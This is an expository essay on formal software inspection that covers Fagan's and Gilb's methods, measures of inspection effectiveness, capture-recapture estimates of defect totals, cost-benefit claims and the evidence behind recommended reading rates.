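# Reading rate, checklists and perspective-based reading in formal document inspection

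## How a formal inspection works

In a formal inspection, a small group of trained colleagues reads a document to find defects, meaning flaws that someone would have to correct. The reading is planned, and the inspectors follow set steps, take set roles and keep records. Software engineers developed the practice on requirements, designs, program code and test plans, but other long documents are hard to check for the same reasons, whether a colleague or an AI system wrote them. The checkers have only a few hours, and nobody knows how many defects the document holds. A checker who finds twelve defects may have caught nearly all of them, or one in ten.

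Michael Fagan, a manager at IBM, moved from hardware to software development in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalled that errors in silicon meant scrapping the parts, so he had asked teams of engineers to study hardware designs before release, and they found many defects that testing had missed. He tried the same on part of an operating system, varying the number of inspectors and their roles, measuring the results and interviewing the participants until further changes brought no improvement. This took three and a half years. In 1976 he published the procedure that most later versions copy, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. He had tuned it on live projects, and his history gives no figures for the individual changes, so rules such as "four people" or "two hours at most" were originally based on one company's experience.

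The other influential version comes from Tom Gilb, a consultant, who described it with Dorothy Graham in a 1993 book. It keeps the basic structure of Fagan's method. ACCU's *Software Inspection*, a review of the book for a programmers' association, names Fagan as the inventor of inspection, and Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, treats Gilb's process as an expanded Fagan inspection.

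### Who takes part

Fagan recommended a team of four. The moderator runs the inspection, from booking the room to checking the corrections, and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The author wrote the document, answers questions about it and later corrects it. The reader paraphrases the document aloud to the group in the meeting, although in the experimental literature "reader" means anyone who studies the document. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development*, a manual from the late 1970s, reserves this job for someone other than the author, because an author's own interpretation can hide an error. The remaining inspectors usually come from the neighbouring stages of work; a tester, for instance, will notice a requirement that can't be tested.

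*Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, from NASA's software handbook, adds a recorder, whose job IBM left to the moderator. NASA also advises managers not to attend inspections and forbids the use of defect counts to evaluate authors. IBM was cautious about this use for a practical reason. Inspectors know that their own work will be inspected next, and if the counts affected careers, they would start to play down the number and severity of the defects they found.

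### The six steps

Fagan's article begins with the overview; IBM's manual put a planning step in front, which makes the usual six.

In planning, the moderator decides whether a document that its author believes complete is fit to inspect. StickyMinds' *Generic Entry and Exit Criteria for Inspection* gives example criteria: someone has run the spelling and grammar checks, the applicable rules exist in writing, the author has volunteered the document, and a five-minute look finds nothing alarming. CMCrossroads' *Inspection Entry & Exit Criteria from Gilb/Graham* explains that one organisation used these criteria after adapting them from Gilb and Graham. The moderator then picks the team, divides the material into pieces that fit a meeting, and sends it out. The inspection record starts at this stage, with the names, the sections under inspection and the hours spent.

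In the overview, the author briefly explains to the whole group what the document is for and how its parts fit together. IBM usually skipped this step for code, since the same people had already inspected the design.

Each participant then prepares alone, using the document, the earlier document it should match (for a design, the requirements), a checklist, and a ranking of the error types found most often in recent inspections. Participants make private notes on suspected defects and record the hours they spent. Under NASA's procedure, the moderator reviews the notes and hours before deciding whether to hold the meeting.

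At the meeting the reader paraphrases the document and the others interrupt with questions. The group discusses each question only until it recognises a defect, without looking for solutions. The moderator records the defect with a type, a category (missing, wrong or extra) and a severity, then moves on. In Fagan's sample list, a program's use of the wrong variable to count the spaces at the start of a name is recorded as "logic, wrong, major", while a redundant check for a space is "extra" and "minor". Sessions last at most two hours because Fagan observed that detection declined after that. Within a day, the moderator turns the agreed list of defects into a written report.

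During rework, the author corrects the listed defects. Fagan wanted every defect resolved, whereas NASA requires this only for major defects and lets the author decide about the rest as time and cost allow.

During follow-up, the moderator checks the corrections and looks for any new defects they have introduced. Under Fagan's rule, the whole document goes back for a second inspection if the author has reworked more than five percent of the material. Otherwise, the moderator tests it against the exit criteria, the measured conditions it must meet before the next stage, and signs it off. The organisation records the defect counts and hours in a database and uses them to rank error types and estimate time for future inspections.

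### What preparation is for

Fagan and Gilb disagree about the stage at which inspectors find most errors. In Fagan's article, participants prepare in order to understand the design. They sometimes spot flagrant errors, but he expected far fewer at this stage than in the meeting, whose only objective is to find errors. He later wrote that adding even one more objective significantly degrades detection, and cited experimentation without giving its results. The IBM manual goes further, claiming that a group tends to find more errors than its members would find in total by working separately.

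Gilb moved the search for defects to a step before the meeting, which he called "checking". Each person tries to find as many major issues as possible, specifically ones that no colleague will bring, so everybody gets at least one special role. In the logging meeting that follows, the group records at least one item a minute, which can be a suspected defect, a suggested improvement or a question to the author. The leader, Gilb's term for the moderator, cuts off most other talk. An editor, often the author, classifies the items afterwards and decides which are defects. The leader then confirms that the editor took some written action on every item, but leaves the correctness of that action to the editor. Gilb also added a session of at most half an hour, straight after logging, in which the team looks at how people work to find the causes of the major defects.

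In Fagan's view, inspectors find most defects in the meeting and how they read beforehand matters rather little, whereas in Gilb's view they find most defects while reading alone, so the instructions for that reading deserve the most care. NASA's current guidance takes a middle position, in which inspectors identify potential defects in preparation and still use the meeting to find, classify and record defects.

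Published accounts differ on how participants prepare for a Fagan inspection. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, classify its preparation as ad hoc, which means reading with no instruction beyond "find defects". In his 1976 article, Fagan tells participants to study checklists, but in his history he says that he later eliminated them because software tools could catch the mechanical errors they listed. Researchers who compare a new method with "Fagan inspection" therefore have to state which reading instruction they gave.

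### The measures

A major defect is one expected to cause a failure or a significant later cost. IBM defined it for programs as an error that would cause a malfunction or prevent the expected results. All other counted defects are minor. The distinction keeps an inspection that found thirty spelling mistakes from looking better than one that found three contradictions.

Four measures can be calculated from the inspection records. Effectiveness is the number of defects found divided by the number present. Fagan called this "error detection efficiency", which is easily confused with efficiency, the number of defects found per person-hour. Defect density is the number of defects per page or per thousand lines of code. Reading rate is the number of pages or lines read per hour, and is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes a person reading alone or a team going through the text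 in a meeting.

For example, a 10-page document might contain 40 defects, 10 of them major. Three people each prepare for two hours, then meet with the author for one hour. The team finds 20 defects, including 6 major ones.

- Effectiveness is 20/40, or 50 percent. For major defects alone it is 6/10, or 60 percent.
- Preparation took 6 person-hours and the meeting 4, so efficiency is 20/10, or 2 defects per person-hour. Counting another 6 person-hours for planning, overview and follow-up lowers it to 1.25.
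- The density of defects found is 2 per page; the density of defects present was 4 per page.
- The reading rate was 5 pages an hour for each person in preparation and 10 pages an hour for the team in the meeting.

Inspections also add calendar time, which person-hours don't measure. Porter and colleagues estimated that inspections lengthened one release of a telephone switch at AT&T from 60 weeks to 70, largely because it is hard to schedule some 1,500 meetings of four or five busy people.

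The more serious trouble is the number 40. Real teams do not have it. Here is the same inspection, with the same hours and the same 20 defects found, on three different 10-page documents:

| | Good document | The document above | Bad document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Defects found | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Found per page | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Found per person-hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
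| Effectiveness | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Left per page | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

The team can observe only the second, third and fourth rows, and these are identical. If another document yields 40 defects next month, it may contain twice as many defects, or the team may have found twice as large a share of them. The IBM manual warns against judging programmers by their error counts because, all else being equal, a better inspection finds more errors.

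Fagan got round this by assuming that a team's effectiveness stays fairly constant. If past inspections found half the defects and this one found ten, ten remain. Teams work out their past effectiveness by counting the defects that surface later. After testing and six months of use, for example, Fagan put the share of defects found by one program's inspections at 82 percent. Exit criteria in Gilb's tradition use the same arithmetic. The StickyMinds template allows at most 0.3 major defects per page to remain, by calculation, or 3 for beginners. If a team that normally finds 60 percent of major defects finds 6 in a ten-page document, it will infer that there were 10. That leaves 4, or 0.4 per page, so the document fails the stricter limit. But if the team hurried this time and found only 30 percent, there were 20 major defects and 14 remain. The template also requires the average checking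 rate to be within 20 percent of the known optimum, and marks this condition as dangerous to waive, presumably because a team could otherwise pass a document by skimming it.

In ACCU's *Quality Manifesto*, Gilb sets the limit below 1.0 major defect per 300-word page and says that most requirements documents have about 100. The figure of 100 comes from his own clients and depends heavily on how strictly his checkers defined "major".

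### How researchers test a way of reading

Because the total number of defects in a document is normally unknown, experiments use one whose defects the researchers already know. The researchers either plant the defects or use a real document whose defects were found in earlier work, and they keep a master list. They then assign readers, preferably at random, to different instructions, give everyone the same document and a similar amount of time, and score each person's report against the list. They measure effectiveness, the share of listed defects found, and often the time taken. Because some people are much better at finding defects than others, many experimenters have each participant inspect two documents in two rounds, and vary the order so that practice is not mistaken for an effect of the method.

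The design has weaknesses. Readers may report real defects that are missing from the master list, and the researchers must decide whether to credit them. A planted defect may also be easier to see than one that an author made unknowingly and then wrote the surrounding text to fit. A score that counts only hits leaves out false alarms, which take up an author's time in real work.

Three kinds of instruction recur in these comparisons. In ad hoc reading, readers decide for themselves how to look for defects. In checklist-based reading, every reader uses the same list of questions or defect types. In scenario-based reading, each reader follows a written procedure for a limited task, such as checking only the interfaces or deriving test cases from the requirements, and the other readers on the team are expected to cover the rest.

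The team is the natural unit to score, and researchers can score one without holding a meeting. A nominal team pools the defects that its members found alone, counting each defect once. If the first reader finds defects 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second finds 3, 4 and 5, and the third finds 1 and 6, their separate counts add up to nine, but the nominal team has found six. Comparing those six with the defects the same three people record after a real meeting shows which defects the meeting added and which it lost.

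## What share of defects inspections remove

Fagan published results from three projects in 1976, and he counted something different in each. The 82 percent figure comes from Aetna, an insurance company in Connecticut, rather than from IBM. Two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, and three to five people inspected the design and later the code. They found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing turned up 8 more per thousand and six months of use turned up none, so the share is 38 out of 46. That share covers both inspections together, and the 46 includes only errors noticed by the end of those six months.

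On a systems-programming project, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. That count excludes errors customers found after release. Fagan noted that each inspection on its own must have found a smaller share.

Fagan's most careful comparison, on part of an IBM operating system, doesn't give the share of errors that inspections removed. Three programmers designed the part and thirteen coded it, with inspections along the way. Fagan compared it with a sample that had gone through walk-throughs, which are less formal meetings where the author leads colleagues through the work and they discuss alternatives as well as errors. In later testing, the inspected sample had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines. The share this implies for inspections depends on how effective the walk-throughs were. Assuming both samples began with equally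 many errors per thousand lines, inspections removed 69 percent if the walk-throughs removed half, and about half if the walk-throughs removed a fifth.

### The average of 57 percent

Many companies later published their own figures, which Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) gathered in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* to simulate what inspections save. They put the lowest, most likely and highest share of defects found at 19, 57 and 70 percent for code inspections, and at 25, 57 and 84 percent for design inspections. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite this work when they state that inspections find on average only 57 percent of the defects in code and design documents.

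The 57 percent figure is based on rather little evidence. For design, it is the midpoint between 54 percent, from one large project, and an industry mean from the consultant Capers Jones. For code, it is the average of five sources, including a laboratory experiment in which inspections by 59 data-processing professionals found 38 percent of defects. Briand and colleagues also used 57 percent as the peak of the distribution in their simulation, which for code has a long lower tail. The mean works out at about 49 percent for code and 55 percent for design.

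The ends of the range are even less comparable, because the 25 percent for design comes from informal reviews and the 84 percent is an average of two kinds of specification at one IBM laboratory. The table lists Fagan's own results alongside some of those that Briand and colleagues and Porter and colleagues collected.

| Inspection | Share found | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| IBM in Britain, 6,271-line program | 93% | defects detected over the program's life cycle |
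| Aetna, design and code together | 82% | errors known after testing and six months of use |
| Bull HN, code | about 70% | defects known at the end of system test |
| Systems-programming project, design and code together | about 67% | errors reported during development |
| Fourteen students, C program | 67% | 45 planted defects |
| Nine student teams, requirements | 35% for the average team | 99 planted defects |
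| Hewlett-Packard, code | 19% | defects that testing could also find |

Part of the gap between 82 and 57 percent comes from counting two inspections instead of one. If a design inspection catches 57 percent of the design defects and a code inspection catches 57 percent of those left, together they catch 82 percent. Defects that arise during coding face only one inspection, so the real combined figure would be lower. Fagan's number is therefore too high a standard for a single review.

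Briand and colleagues also warned that companies with encouraging results are the most likely to publish. They doubted that this bias was large enough to undermine their benchmarks, but they called it an open question, and their data end in 1997. I would guess that a competent single inspection removes about 57 percent of defects, though anything from a third to three quarters would not surprise me.

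### Where the total comes from

Every share in the table needs a total, and researchers have three ways of getting one.

Researchers can plant defects in a document so that they know the exact total. The nine teams in the table, each made up of three students, inspected the same requirements document, which contained 99 planted defects. The average team found 35 percent of them, and all nine together found 78 percent. No defect was found by all nine teams. Because the inspectors were students, professionals might find a different share.

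Companies more often count the defects found later, in testing and in use. Porter and colleagues consider this the most accurate method, though the result comes long after the inspection. It can only overstate the share removed, because the total leaves out defects that nobody has found. If the Aetna program contained another 10 errors per thousand statements that no user had yet triggered, the share was 38 out of 56, or 68 percent.

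Counting the defects found after an inspection can also make the inspection look more effective than it was. In a study of more than 100 code inspections at AT&T, 60 percent of the issues that inspectors recorded had no effect on how the software ran. Testers will never find such issues, even if inspectors miss them. Suppose an inspection records 40 issues, of which 24 are of this kind, and testing then finds 16 more defects. The inspectors appear to have found 40 out of 56, or 71 percent, but they found only 16 of the 32 defects that can make the program fail, which is half. Hewlett-Packard's figure of 19 percent is so low partly because it leaves out issues that testing could not have found.

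The remaining method is statistical, and a team can use it on the day of the inspection.

### Estimating the total from two readers' lists

Inspectors can estimate how many defects a document contains with capture-recapture estimation, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Inspectors can treat each reader's list of defects as a catch.

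Suppose two people read the same document separately. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader caught 10 of the first reader's 20, which is half. If that person catches half of everything, then 15 is half of the total, and the document holds 30 defects:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them the readers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, or 83 percent of 30, and about 5 remain.

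The calculation allows one reader to be better than the other, but it assumes that they work independently and that, for any given reader, every defect is equally easy to spot, which is seldom true. Suppose the document also contains 20 defects that neither reader could have recognised, perhaps because both lack the same background knowledge. The two lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50, and the readers found half of them.

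Defects that are merely hard to find cause a weaker version of the same effect. Two readers tend to find the same easy defects, and the large overlap makes it look as if few defects remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects, a thousand times for each combination of reader skill and defect difficulty. In one group of runs, each reader had a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one. The last column below is the average number found divided by the typical estimate.

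| Hard defects among the 30 | Share really found | Typical estimate of the total | Share the team would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 29 | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 21 | 95% |
| 20 | 41% | 13 | 94% |

The values in the last column barely change, so a team that had missed more than half the defects would be about as confident as one that had missed almost none.

The statistician Chapman's refinement adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5, in the example. It still works when the lists have nothing in common and the simple formula would divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger tried six estimators and preferred Chapman's for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Hard defects are still a problem, though. With 20 hard defects and a rule that an inspection must find at least 57 percent, Chapman's estimator led to the right decision in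 about 2 percent of the simulated inspections.

The estimate can also be too high. If a moderator tells one reader to check the interfaces and the other to check the calculations, their lists will hardly overlap. Lists of 20 and 15 defects with 2 in common produce an estimate of 150. El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore advise against giving the two readers different things to look for when the team plans to use this method.

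An estimate based on comparing two inspectors' defect lists is better at showing that many defects remain than that few do. If two people with the same instructions find mostly different defects, there are probably many more. If their lists agree, they may have found nearly everything, or they may both have missed the same defects.

### Whether early removal saves money

The usual argument for inspection is that defects cost less to fix early. According to Fagan, rework is 10 to 100 times cheaper in the first half of development than in the second. On the IBM operating-system component, design inspections saved a net 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines, code inspections saved 51, and coding productivity rose 23 percent. A further inspection, of the unit tests, took 20 hours more per thousand lines than it saved.

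Briand and colleagues turned the argument into a formula. They took 1.46 hours as the typical cost of finding and fixing a defect through code inspection, and 6 hours through testing, where the highest figure was 17 hours, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The share of detection costs that an inspection saves is its effectiveness multiplied by the saving on each defect:

0.57 × (1 − 1.46 / 6) = 0.43

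With the full range of published values in place of the typical ones, their simulated saving averaged 39 percent.

Porter and colleagues accept that inspections find defects, but they argue that most such calculations overstate the benefit. Analysts tend to assume that every defect the inspectors caught would otherwise have reached customers, although testers would have caught some. They assign each one the average cost of a defect found in testing, although many would never have shown up in a test. They also assume that testing shrinks in proportion to the number of defects removed, but in the experience of Porter and colleagues, testers run the same test suites whether or not anyone has inspected the code. The formula above relies on this last assumption, since it subtracts 6 hours of testing for each defect that inspection removes.

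A project at Hewlett-Packard shows how much the estimated saving from inspections depends on assumptions about the later work they avoid. Inspectors spent 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects. The company's analysts estimated that finding a critical defect saved 20 hours of system testing and finding a noncritical one saved 6 hours of maintenance, for a net saving of 618 hours. But unit and module testing on the same project had found defects at about 6 hours each. If each critical defect is also valued at 6 hours, the net saving falls to 450 hours, nearly all of it from the noncritical defects. If those defects would never have caused problems, the inspections saved only 72 hours of later work, less than the 90 hours they took.

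The best-known claim of this kind for requirements is Doolan's calculation that inspection saved nearly 30 hours for every hour invested. *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method* (Doolan, 1992) describes a group at Shell Research that maintained software for processing seismic data. From March 1988 to August 1989 the group inspected 11 requirements specifications, about 500 pages in all, and logged two to three defects per page, roughly half of them major. The claim has the same weakness because nobody knew how many defects the specifications contained, so Doolan could not give the share removed.

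Doolan estimated the return on inspections by assuming that every defect would otherwise have survived into the released software. He counted each major defect as one fault report, which took the group about a week of work to resolve. He counted 25 minor defects as one report, and a "super-major" defect, one that would have made the software virtually useless, as ten. The inspection with the highest return covered 15 pages and took 131 hours. It found 125 major, 8 super-major and 127 minor defects, equivalent to 210 reports. At 40 hours each, resolving them would have taken 8,400 hours, a return of 64 to 1. But Doolan expected people to catch most super-major defects before release even without an inspection. Without those eight, the return drops to about 40 to 1. It would drop much further if developers had noticed half the major defects while writing the code, as I suspect they often would.

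He also cautioned against giving the inspections all the credit. Before 1987 the group had paid almost no attention to requirements, and he thought that just writing them down had been an enormous benefit.

The evidence from Bull HN is harder to dismiss because it comes from within one project. Developers there chose not to inspect some rewritten code, and testing it then took six hours per failure. They stopped and inspected the code, and found defects at less than an hour each. Even if many of those defects would never have caused a failure, inspection would still have taken less time per failure prevented.

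None of these calculations includes delay. Porter and colleagues count the ten weeks that inspections added to the AT&T release as a real cost, because a late product can lose its market and the staff and laboratories stay tied up. Fagan maintained in 2002 that inspections shorten the time to delivery, and Hewlett-Packard estimated that they saved 1.8 months on one 50,000-line project. Both figures are estimates, because nobody repeated either project under different rules to compare the times.

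## Recommended reading rates and the data behind them

The hours an inspection takes depend mainly on how fast people read, so organisations usually choose a reading rate in advance. Recommended rates for prose documents range from under two to twenty pages an hour.

Fagan published two sets of rates in 1976, one for IBM's operating-system work and one for the Aetna program. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) described practice at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs unmanned space missions for NASA. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) sets a rate limit for most types of document. Rolf Götz, a systems engineer who used Gilb's method for a client, gave Gilb's rate in a comment on his own Modern Analyst article, *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice*. Smart Bear Software,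 which sells a code review tool, published its advice on the website CM Crossroads after a study at Cisco Systems.

| Source | Who reads, and when | Unit | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, operating-system work | each inspector alone, in preparation | lines of code, without comments | 100 for design, 125 for code |
| Fagan, operating-system work | team of four, in the meeting | lines of code, without comments | 130 for design, 150 for code |
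| Fagan, Aetna program | each inspector alone, in preparation | lines of code, without comments | 898 for design, 709 for code |
| Fagan, Aetna program | team of three to five, in the meeting | lines of code, without comments | 652 for design, 539 for code |
| Kelly and colleagues | team, in the meeting | pages of 38 single-spaced lines | at most 20 (40 pages in two hours) |
| NASA | team, in the meeting | pages of technical content | at most 10 for code, 15 for plans and software requirements, 20 for designs and tests |
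| Gilb, as reported in Modern Analyst | each checker alone, before the meeting | pages of 300 words, without commentary | under 2 |
| Smart Bear, in CM Crossroads | each reviewer at a screen, with no meeting | lines of code | under 500, and at most 400 lines at once |

Fagan also measured designs in lines of code, presumably the code they would become, since one statement of a finished design stood for three to ten instructions. He offered the operating-system rates as conservative figures for a first schedule and expected each project to replace them with rates from its own records. He didn't claim that faster inspectors would miss more defects.

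If anything, his Aetna figures suggest the opposite. The meetings there went about four to five times as fast as on operating-system work, yet the Aetna inspections caught 82 percent of known errors, compared with about two thirds. A business program in COBOL is probably much easier to follow than part of an operating system, so a rate that suits one may be far too fast or too slow for the other.

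NASA's limits are also provisional. Under NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (1993), projects set their own maximum from their data and experience. The 2013 edition keeps this principle and adds the limits as a "starting metric". Its limit of 20 pages an hour for designs equals the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's 40 pages in two hours, and may well come from there.

### Why the rates differ more than tenfold

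Part of the gap comes from the difference in units. If a line of the laboratory's documents held about twelve words, a page held about 450, and twenty pages an hour was about 9,000 words an hour. Gilb's limit is 600 words an hour, one fifteenth of that.

The two rates also apply to different steps, NASA's limits to the meeting and Gilb's rate to the reading in which people first look for defects. NASA's standard gives no page rate for preparation, only a warning that the package may be too large if people need more than a week to prepare. At 9,000 words an hour, reading every sentence aloud would mean speaking 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of ordinary speech, and would leave no time for questions. A team at that limit must therefore be going over the main points of a text it already knows.

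Gilb's checkers also do more with each page. According to Götz, they compare it with glossaries, source documents, related documents and software models. Reading the 300 words on a page takes a minute or two, and the checker spends the rest of the half hour or more on these comparisons. Few teams could check a long document this way, so checkers usually sample one to three pages.

The definition of a defect matters at least as much. Inspectors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found about one defect for every two pages, and one major defect for every eight. People who use Gilb's method look for any breach of a set of written rules, such as a sentence that some readers could take in two ways. Scrum Inc., a training company, describes a Gilb exercise in which participants found 33 defects in an hour, which Gilb took to be about a third of those on the page. Someone noting down 33 defects on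 one page can't cover twenty pages in the same hour. *Agile Specification Quality Control*, a conference session by Tom Gilb and his son Kai, uses the defect density per 300 words to estimate how many defects the team has missed, so inspectors need to search a small amount of text thoroughly.

Different ways of counting defects explain why the slowest method comes with one of the lowest claims of effectiveness. Götz expects checkers to find at most 30 percent of the defects even at Gilb's rate, because they have only a limited number of sources to check against. His total includes every breach of the rules, while Aetna's included only known errors, so comparing 30 percent at Gilb's speed with 82 percent at Aetna's doesn't show whether slow reading works.

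### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's 203 inspections

Kelly and colleagues analysed 203 inspections on five projects between February 1987 and April 1990. Only 34 were of source code. The largest group, 92, covered detailed designs, and the rest covered requirements, architectural designs, test plans and test procedures. The average inspection looked like this:

- 5.2 people took part and spent 27.7 staff hours in total, including corrections.
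- They covered 35.4 pages.
- They found 4.2 major and 13.0 minor defects, leaving spelling and grammar out of the count.

Finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours on average, and fixing and checking it took another 0.5.

One aim of the study was to verify earlier findings, including a 1981 report by F. O. Buck of IBM that defect counts fell as the amount of code in an inspection grew. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar trend, with teams finding fewer defects per page as they inspected more pages. The trend held for both major and minor defects but was stronger for minor ones.

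They described this as an effect of the pace of the meeting, but they plotted the number of pages per inspection. The number of pages could stand in for pace because the laboratory limited meetings to two hours. A team with 60 pages has to average at least 30 pages an hour, while a team with 20 pages can go at 10.

The substitution works only if teams use the full two hours. A team that covers 20 pages in one hour works at the same rate as a team that covers 40 pages in two, but the chart would show them as different. The number of pages also affects preparation. People who receive 60 pages have three times as much to prepare as people who receive 20, and if they don't spend three times as long on it, they arrive knowing the document less well. The decline could come from thin preparation, a hurried meeting or both, and page counts can't distinguish these causes.

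The curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted gives about 1.7 defects per page for requirements documents, 0.9 for architectural designs, 0.5 for detailed designs and 0.3 for code. If the teams inspecting code tended to receive longer packages, some of the decline in defects per page at higher speeds would reflect the type of document rather than the speed.

Their written conclusion that adding pages lowers the number of defects found also goes further than their chart supports. The chart shows defects per page, which can fall while the number of defects rises. A team that finds 16 defects in 20 pages has found 0.8 per page. If it finds 20 defects in 40 pages, it has found more defects but only 0.5 per page.

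NASA's 2013 standard cites the study to support the statement that teams become dramatically less effective at higher page rates. Kelly and colleagues did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they could not measure effectiveness.

### The Cisco study

Smart Bear's study is much larger and covers a different kind of reading. For the ten months ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it went into the shared code. They worked without meetings, using Smart Bear's own tool, which showed the old and new code side by side and let reviewers comment on particular lines. The tool recorded the size, person-hours and defects of each review, giving Smart Bear data on 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

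The company reported in CM Crossroads that the number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines, and it called 400 lines the absolute maximum. It also reported that reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they went faster. It recommended staying below 400 to 500 lines an hour and concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

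The vendor of the tool ran the analysis, and its article omits the statistical methods, referring readers to a book chapter instead. The totals work out at 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large reviews pulled up the average, or Cisco's developers often exceeded that maximum.

Smart Bear also interprets low defect density in two opposite ways. In large or fast reviews, it takes low density as a sign that reviewers did a poor job. But in about 15 percent of the reviews, authors had added explanatory notes for the reviewers beforehand, and those reviews found hardly any defects. Smart Bear took this to mean that the authors had spotted their own mistakes while writing the notes. It checked this by reading 300 of these reviews, and found many reviewers who argued with the notes or looked beyond them. It describes no such check for the large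 or fast reviews, some of which may have found little because the code was simple or had already been through other checks.

Smart Bear's advice to stop after 60 minutes doesn't follow from the two limits it is based on. Smart Bear reasons that if people should review at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 lines an hour, they should review for at most an hour. But someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits and takes two hours. Smart Bear also appeals to other research on concentration, which may well support a break after 60 to 90 minutes. Fagan, whose own limit was two hours, saw teams' error detection recover after they had done something else for a while.

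### Threshold or gradual decline

Some of Smart Bear's figures suggest that defect density falls smoothly as reading speed rises, with no threshold that a team could simply stay below. Smart Bear tells readers to expect about 15 defects an hour, and more only when the review covers fewer than 150 lines. If reviewers find 15 an hour at any speed, they find 75 defects per thousand lines at 200 lines an hour, 37.5 at 400, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. A chart of these numbers has no boundary, but it can appear to have one because the curve drops steeply and then flattens. Smart Bear believed that its data showed "exactly where the boundary is" for the size of a review.

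The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's trend is also a decline with no stated breaking point. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, looked for natural cut-offs in NASA's records and found no obvious ones in most of their charts. The evidence fits a gradual decline better than a threshold.

If inspectors find gradually fewer defects as they read faster, the best speed depends on what a missed defect costs. In a hypothetical example, four people read 1,000 lines containing 20 defects and miss another tenth of the defects for every extra 100 lines an hour.

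| Lines per hour | Person-hours of reading | Defects missed | Total hours if each miss costs 5 | Total hours if each miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 1 | 85 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| 400 | 10 | 8 | 50 | 170 |

Total time is lowest at 200 lines an hour if each missed defect adds 5 hours of work, and at 100 if each adds 20. Under this assumption, quadrupling the time lost per missed defect halves the best speed, so a tenfold difference in speed would require a hundredfold difference in time lost per defect. Such differences alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Gilb's rate and NASA's. When each missed defect adds 5 hours, reading at half or twice the best speed raises the total in the table only from 40 hours to 50.

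Finding the best inspection rate for a project requires data on the defects inspectors missed as well as those they found. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction*, a 1988 paper from Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, combines data from several hundred code inspections with the results of later testing to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness. The model's developers used it to recommend preparation times and inspection rates. *Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspection* (1990) reports a similar exercise on more than 900 inspections of software for a telephone switch. There is no particular reason to expect rates derived this way to suit organisations other than the one that collected the data.

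### Reviewing small changes

Many developers have since moved to reviewing small changes as they arrive. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, examined the review policies of 25 open-source projects and the email archives of six large ones, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. Contributors had to submit small, independent and complete changes. Reviewers chose changes in their own area of expertise and commented by email when they had time, without a meeting.

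Rigby and colleagues measured the size of each change, the number of issues reviewers discussed and the calendar time each review took. They didn't measure reading speed, which would be hard to do from an email archive because it records when reviewers replied but not how long they spent reading. These projects control how much a reviewer receives at once and let the reviewer set the pace.

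## Does reading more slowly cause readers to find more?

At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in the Cisco reviews that CM Crossroads described, inspections that covered more material or covered it faster found fewer defects per page or per thousand lines. The recommended rates are based on records like these and on the assumption that a team will find more defects if it slows down. The records don't establish that, because nobody assigned teams to read at different speeds. The slow inspections may have differed from the fast ones in other ways that could explain the pattern.

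### What else could produce the pattern

Reading more slowly may well cause readers to find more, because a reader who spends five minutes on a page has time to look up the requirement behind a sentence and check that the two agree. In thirty seconds, a reader will notice little except what looks wrong by itself.

But recording defects also takes time. A reader stops to write down each one, and the team stops during the meeting to agree on its type and severity. Suppose a team reads two 10-page documents, both at 10 pages an hour, and finds 2 defects in the first and 10 in the second, spending 6 minutes recording each defect.

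| | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Recording defects | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 72 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Rate in the records | 8.3 pages an hour | 5 pages an hour |
| Defects found per page | 0.2 | 1 |

The team read both documents at the same speed and found five times as many defects in the second because it was worse. The records nonetheless show the team slowing from 8.3 to 5 pages an hour, so a manager cannot tell from them alone what slower reading would do. A muddled document can also make slower reading and more defects occur together, even before anyone records anything, because it takes longer to understand and its author probably made more mistakes.

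Differences between readers may explain the pattern. A conscientious engineer may both take longer and find more, in which case making a careless colleague spend as long would achieve less than the records suggest. Skill can also hide a real benefit of reading slowly, if experts read faster than novices and still find more. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, found so much unexplained variation between inspections that they concluded factors other than team size and the number of sessions must matter.

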